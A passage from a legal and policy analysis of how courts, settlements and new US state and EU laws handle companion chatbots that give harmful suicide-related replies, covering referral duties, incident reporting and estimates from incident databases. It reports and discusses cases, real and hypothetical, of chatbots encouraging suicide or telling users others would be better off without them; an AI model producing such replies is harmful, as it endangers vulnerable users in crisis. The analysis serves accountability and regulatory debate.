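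A court or regulator could instead require the company to contact the people it had harmed. In a close precedent, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, of sharing users' health information despite promising to keep it private. The company settled in 2021 and had to notify the affected users. An order against a chatbot provider could require it to search for harmful outputs, tell each recipient that the message was wrong, and report to an independent monitor how many people it had reached.

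Some American courts also make companies pay for medical check-ups for people they have exposed to a poison, before anyone falls ill. The same idea would suit users who have read a harmful output, since seeing a psychiatrist early may prevent the injury they would otherwise sue over. But other states refuse such claims unless the person is already injured, and a provider would object that doctors can't measure the effects of a message as they can those of a chemical.

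An apology is harder to order. Users may see little value in regret dictated by a judge, and American companies could object that the government was forcing them to speak. An order to correct facts is easier to defend legally, but still slow if the company resists. In 2006 a federal judge ordered the large tobacco companies to publish corrective statements about smoking, and they began to do so only in 2017, after years of appeals over the wording. That is too slow for a suicidal user, so court orders are best used to find people the company has neglected and to make it explain itself.

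A settlement is the quickest route, because the parties can agree to terms that a court might hesitate to impose. Families could ask for a letter admitting that the messages were wrong, a copy of the internal review, or a promise to search for other users who received similar messages. The families in the Character.AI cases may have obtained some of this, but because their settlements are secret, the next family can't ask for the same.

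## What companion-chatbot laws require after an incident

A lawsuit is a slow way to get a correction or an explanation, and some companies may go bankrupt before the case ends. Several American states now have laws on companion chatbots that apply whether or not anyone sues. These laws mostly deal with users who express suicidal thoughts, and do much less for users whose chatbot has encouraged suicide.

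### California, Oregon and Washington

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to the company that makes a companion chatbot available to people in the state, even if another company built the model. It covers chatbots that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT probably qualifies, since it keeps information about users between conversations and many of them confide in it.

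The company may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a crisis referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish the details on its website. From 1 July 2027, it must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes its protocols and gives the number of referrals in the previous calendar year. The office posts the data online.

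The Oregon and Washington laws start on 1 January 2027. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers fewer products, applying only to chatbots that remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotional subjects, and keep up a conversation about personal matters. Nomi, whose characters can message users first, fits this definition better than ChatGPT does. Covered chatbots must give suicidal users the number and a link for the 988 lifeline, or for a youth helpline if they are under 25.

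Oregon companies must also post their referral count on a public website every year. According to the Oregon Legislative Assembly's summary of amendments, an earlier draft would have required companies to send this report to the state's health authority. The final law doesn't require any public body to receive or review it.

Washington's House Bill 2225 focuses more on what the chatbot itself says. It requires "reasonable measures" against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Companies must publish the number of referrals on their website and, according to LexBlog, inside the app, where users are more likely to see it.

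Users can sue in all three states. In California and Oregon, someone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington treats a violation as an unfair business practice. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that the state's attorney general will enforce the law. Users can also sue, but the law sets no fixed sum, and Washington's Consumer Protection Act compensates people only for injury to their "business or property". A user might recover the price of a subscription, but probably not damages for a suicidal crisis.

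### When the first referral doesn't work

Of the three state laws, only Oregon's deals with a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot provides "additional intervention". This rule is useful because Nepal and colleagues found that many chatbots drop the subject after one or two refusals.

The law doesn't define the additional intervention. Gluck points out that companies can't tell whether they have to do more than provide resources. Under the law's wording, the chatbot provides the intervention, so apparently no employee has to get involved. A company might comply by having the chatbot ask whether the user is safe and what makes calling difficult. A more cautious company would offer a live conversation with a crisis counsellor.

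The rule could also help some users who have received a harmful output. If a chatbot has just told someone that nobody would miss them, a clinician would be unlikely to approve a next step that didn't correct that claim. But the duty applies only while the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, so the company owes no further intervention to someone who reads the message and closes the app.

### New York and the other states

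New York's first chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025, two months before California's. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes similar duties to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a machine. It does not mention a duty to report the number of referrals each year. The state attorney general enforces the law, so users have to persuade that office to act on their behalf.

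*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii's governor was expected to sign a twelfth. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve that month, with Hawaii still pending, but listed only the same eleven, so eleven is the safest figure.

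All of these laws require crisis referrals for suicidal users. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply the duty to almost any public chatbot that mainly simulates human conversation. Their definition is simpler than Oregon's and makes it harder to argue that a general assistant is not a companion.

### One harmful message in three states

Ana, a hypothetical 34-year-old, uses a companion app that all three western laws cover. One night in February 2027, she writes that she wants to die, and the app shows her the 988 number. Twenty minutes later, the chatbot tells her that her children would be better off without her. Ana closes the app. The following week, an employee reading flagged conversations finds the message and sees that it was wrong.

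| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company counts | One referral | One referral | One referral |
| Where the count goes | To the Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts it online | On a public website | On the company's website and in the app |
| What Ana receives | The referral | The referral, and more help if she keeps expressing suicidal thoughts | The referral |
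| Who must learn of the harmful message | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What she can claim if she proves a violation and an injury | Her losses or $1,000, whichever is greater | Her losses or $1,000, whichever is greater | Losses of money or property |

The referral would first appear in figures published in 2028, because all three laws require companies to report on the previous calendar year. If Ana had not mentioned suicide before the chatbot sent its message, the company might have had no referral to count.

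Ana might also struggle to prove a violation. California requires the company to maintain a protocol for preventing harmful content, and one failure doesn't prove the company lacked one. She would have a slightly better argument in Oregon, which requires a protocol that "prevents" encouragement of suicide, but a judge may doubt that legislators meant to demand perfection. In Washington, she would have to show that the company's measures were unreasonable, which would probably require its internal records.

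An injunction wouldn't get her an explanation either. A court can order a company to follow these laws, but they don't require the company to explain what its chatbot wrote.

### What the referral counts leave out

As written, the three laws require companies to count referrals but not harmful outputs, and they don't require anyone to tell the affected user. Companies must also publish how they try to prevent harmful replies, but the public can't learn how often those measures fail.

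California came close to requiring more. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, lists regular independent audits and an annual count of the times a chatbot "brought up suicidal ideation or actions with the user". A second analysis with the same title, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), shows that both requirements had been dropped by 4 September. The final law also limits companies' reports to the state to the items it lists, so a company that wanted to disclose its chatbot's harmful outputs would have to publish them elsewhere.

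The abandoned count was also flawed. It would have included cases where a chatbot gently asked a withdrawn user whether they were thinking of suicide, although asking is good practice. It might have missed ChatGPT's replies to Viktoria endorsing her suicide, because she raised the subject herself. A useful count would have to cover every harmful output, whoever mentioned suicide first.

The number of referrals is also hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because detection has improved, or because the software has started flagging harmless text such as song lyrics. One user can also account for many referrals. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. If those messages counted as referrals under California's law, his conversations would have added dozens to the total, and a reader might have taken the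 higher number as a sign that the safeguards were working.

None of these laws prohibits a company from writing to Ana. Doing so may be prudent, because the California and Oregon laws leave the company's duties under other laws in place, including any duty to help someone it has endangered.

### The laws of September and October 2026

On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 bills on children and technology, including "Adam's Law", a chatbot bill named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces its text. The law does more for people affected by an incident than the three western laws do, but only if they are under 18. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027.

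Adam's Law requires an independent auditor to check whether the company has complied. The state attorney general can demand a copy of the auditor's report for good cause but must keep it confidential. From 2028, the attorney general will also publish a yearly report on the audits. The day before he signed Adam's Law, Newsom signed laws to create a register of AI auditors, who must be financially independent of the companies they check, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

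The law doesn't require companies to report individual incidents to the state, but it does require them to give outsiders a way to report child safety incidents to the company. The Australian counsellor whose 13-year-old client said a chatbot had told him to kill himself could have used such a channel. But the section that creates it doesn't require companies to answer reports, so a company could collect them and treat them as OpenAI treated the complaint from Viktoria's family.

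A company that finds a "credible and imminent threat" can choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. Notifying parents is therefore optional, although Lecher reports that companies will have to alert them if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A company that notifies a parent must also tell the child. It must not notify the parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm, which is a sensible exception for unsafe homes.

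A company that chooses to notify a parent must do so "as soon as practicable". With no fixed deadline, it will be hard to prove that a company was late.

If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot, it must also notify a parent where practicable, unless it has already done so. The quoted phrase could mean that the company learned of the harm from the conversations, or that the conversations led to it. On the second reading, a company could avoid the duty by denying that its chatbot was to blame, which would defeat much of the duty's purpose.

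The company must also keep the relevant conversations in an exportable form for at least three years, and may not delete the child's account during that time. This could matter a great deal to families, because the Raines found their son's conversations by searching his devices, and a family without a password might never find them. Parents can still request a child's data under California's privacy act, but this law doesn't require the company to send them the conversations.

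The law doesn't require the notice to mention a harmful output, so a parent who gets the notice may not learn what the chatbot wrote. OpenAI's Trusted Contact alerts have the same gap. The law also doesn't require the company to tell the child that the chatbot's message was wrong.

The law indirectly helps adults a little, because a company that prefers not to check ages can give all its users the protections for children, including the crisis protections. But the duties to notify a parent and keep records after serious self-harm apply only to child users, so they would not help Ana.

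New York's law instead bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, including messages that encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek damages, the closure of a chatbot or the destruction of data. ABC News mentions no incident reports, audits, or notices to users or parents.

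Before ordering a company to destroy data, a court should make sure that affected families can get a copy of any harmful conversation.

### Reporting incidents to an authority

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires something closer to an incident report. The provider of a "high-risk" AI system must tell a national authority about a serious incident, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health that the system caused directly or indirectly.

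The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 73 won't cover most companion chatbots, because companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes software that infers emotions from biometric data such as voice or face, but an app that only reads a user's messages doesn't use biometric data.

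Article 55 of the Act is more relevant to a company like OpenAI. It requires the builders of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and it has applied since August 2025. A start-up that rents such a model for its companion app has no duty under this article. The start-up may be the only company that knows about an incident, in which case the builder can't report it unless the start-up discloses it.

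*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports under the two articles go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. It also argues that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. If Ana lived in France and recovered without injury, her case would probably not qualify. Neither article requires the company to contact her.

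California and New York also have incident laws for companies that build the most advanced models, but these cover catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. One person's suicidal crisis is far below that threshold. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU and these two states required reports of AI incidents. Canada had no such requirement, though it has been considering a bill in 2026. China's companion rules require a call to a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger, but the call is meant to get the user help, not to report on the chatbot.

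### Counting incidents from news reports

Without reports from companies, researchers have to rely mainly on the press. Mengesha and colleagues searched two public databases that collect news stories about AI incidents. They looked for conversations in the United States in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
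|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD's incident monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated number of such conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The database totals overstate the number of individual cases. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches that year, but three were safety tests and another three were broad warnings or statistics.

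The estimate of 4 million has problems too. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and applied it to all American chatbot users. They then assumed that 60% of the replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. These rates come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, so they probably overstate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. The bad replies also include those that merely failed to discourage suicide, so the estimate covers more than harmful output.

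Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the gap would still be large. There would have been about 4,000 such conversations in 2025, while the databases together held fewer than ten individual cases. Most people who receive a harmful output don't die, sue or contact a journalist. By comparison, the companies that answered Australia's regulator had confirmed 672 user reports about self-harm in one quarter.

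Mengesha and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in the totals, because an error that was the same in both years would largely cancel out when the years are compared. They estimate that the share of conversations that went badly fell from about 60% in 2024 to a third in 2025, while the number of such conversations rose because people used chatbots much more. They calculate a 59% chance that chatbots became safer per conversation as use grew, and a 32% chance that the data are insufficient to tell.

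They conclude that measuring harms this private requires surveys and data from the companies. The western laws will require companies to publish some data, but a referral count would not have helped much here because the calculation needs the share of replies that were harmful, which none of these laws requires companies to report.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

Privacy is the most serious objection to making companies count and report harmful outputs. Even if the published figure identifies no one, somebody has to read intimate conversations to produce it, and most of the people in them never agreed to that. Small counts can also make people identifiable. If an app reported one death in Oregon in a year when a local newspaper covered a suicide, readers could guess who had died.

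A company can reduce both risks. It could give figures for the whole country, or ranges where the numbers are small. It could also estimate the rate of harmful outputs by reading a random sample of conversations instead of all of them. Suppose trained staff read 10,000 conversations in which the chatbot had issued a crisis referral, with names removed. If 1% contained a harmful output, the true rate for such conversations would probably be between 0.8% and 1.2%. This sample would miss harmful outputs in conversations without a referral, so the company would need a second sample from other flagged chats.

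A second worry is that companies will issue too many referrals. In California and Oregon, a missed referral could cost a company $1,000 or more, while an unnecessary one costs it nothing. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend showing the 988 number at every mention of death. This would annoy grieving users, and some people in crisis say hotline prompts make them stop talking.

This is a good objection to the present laws, which reward referrals and require little else. It is much weaker against counting harmful outputs, because adding a hotline number doesn't make a message that encourages suicide any less harmful. Counting harmful outputs would, however, tempt providers to avoid looking for them or to define them narrowly. An independent auditor could counter this by choosing the sample and checking some of the staff's decisions.

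Companies also object to the cost. According to the California Legislature's second analysis, TechNet, a technology trade group, told legislators that annual reports and audits would "add significant costs" for general-purpose chatbots without making users much safer. TechNet had a point that a referral count alone would do little for safety. But counting harmful outputs seems affordable for a large company. Reading the sample of 10,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one full-time job for a year. The state expects to collect and publish the referral reports with its existing staff.

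This would be harder for small companies, especially if they also had to pay for an audit. A regulator could let them read a smaller sample or just report every complaint they confirm. Nomi, for example, confirmed two complaints in three months.

TechNet also objected to letting users sue. It argued that they could sue over trivial glitches, such as a late reminder that the chatbot isn't human, and that private suits encourage secret settlements. The Character.AI cases support the point about settlements. TechNet wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. That would make enforcement more consistent, but someone like Ana would have to wait for an official to take up her case.

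Industry opposition can also soften when legislators amend a bill. In April 2026, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed Adam's Law unless it was amended, but the Chamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) still called the bill "an important step in the right direction". The bill became law five months later with OpenAI's support. A duty to tell users about harmful outputs might meet more resistance, because each notice would give its recipient a reason to complain and written evidence to show a lawyer.
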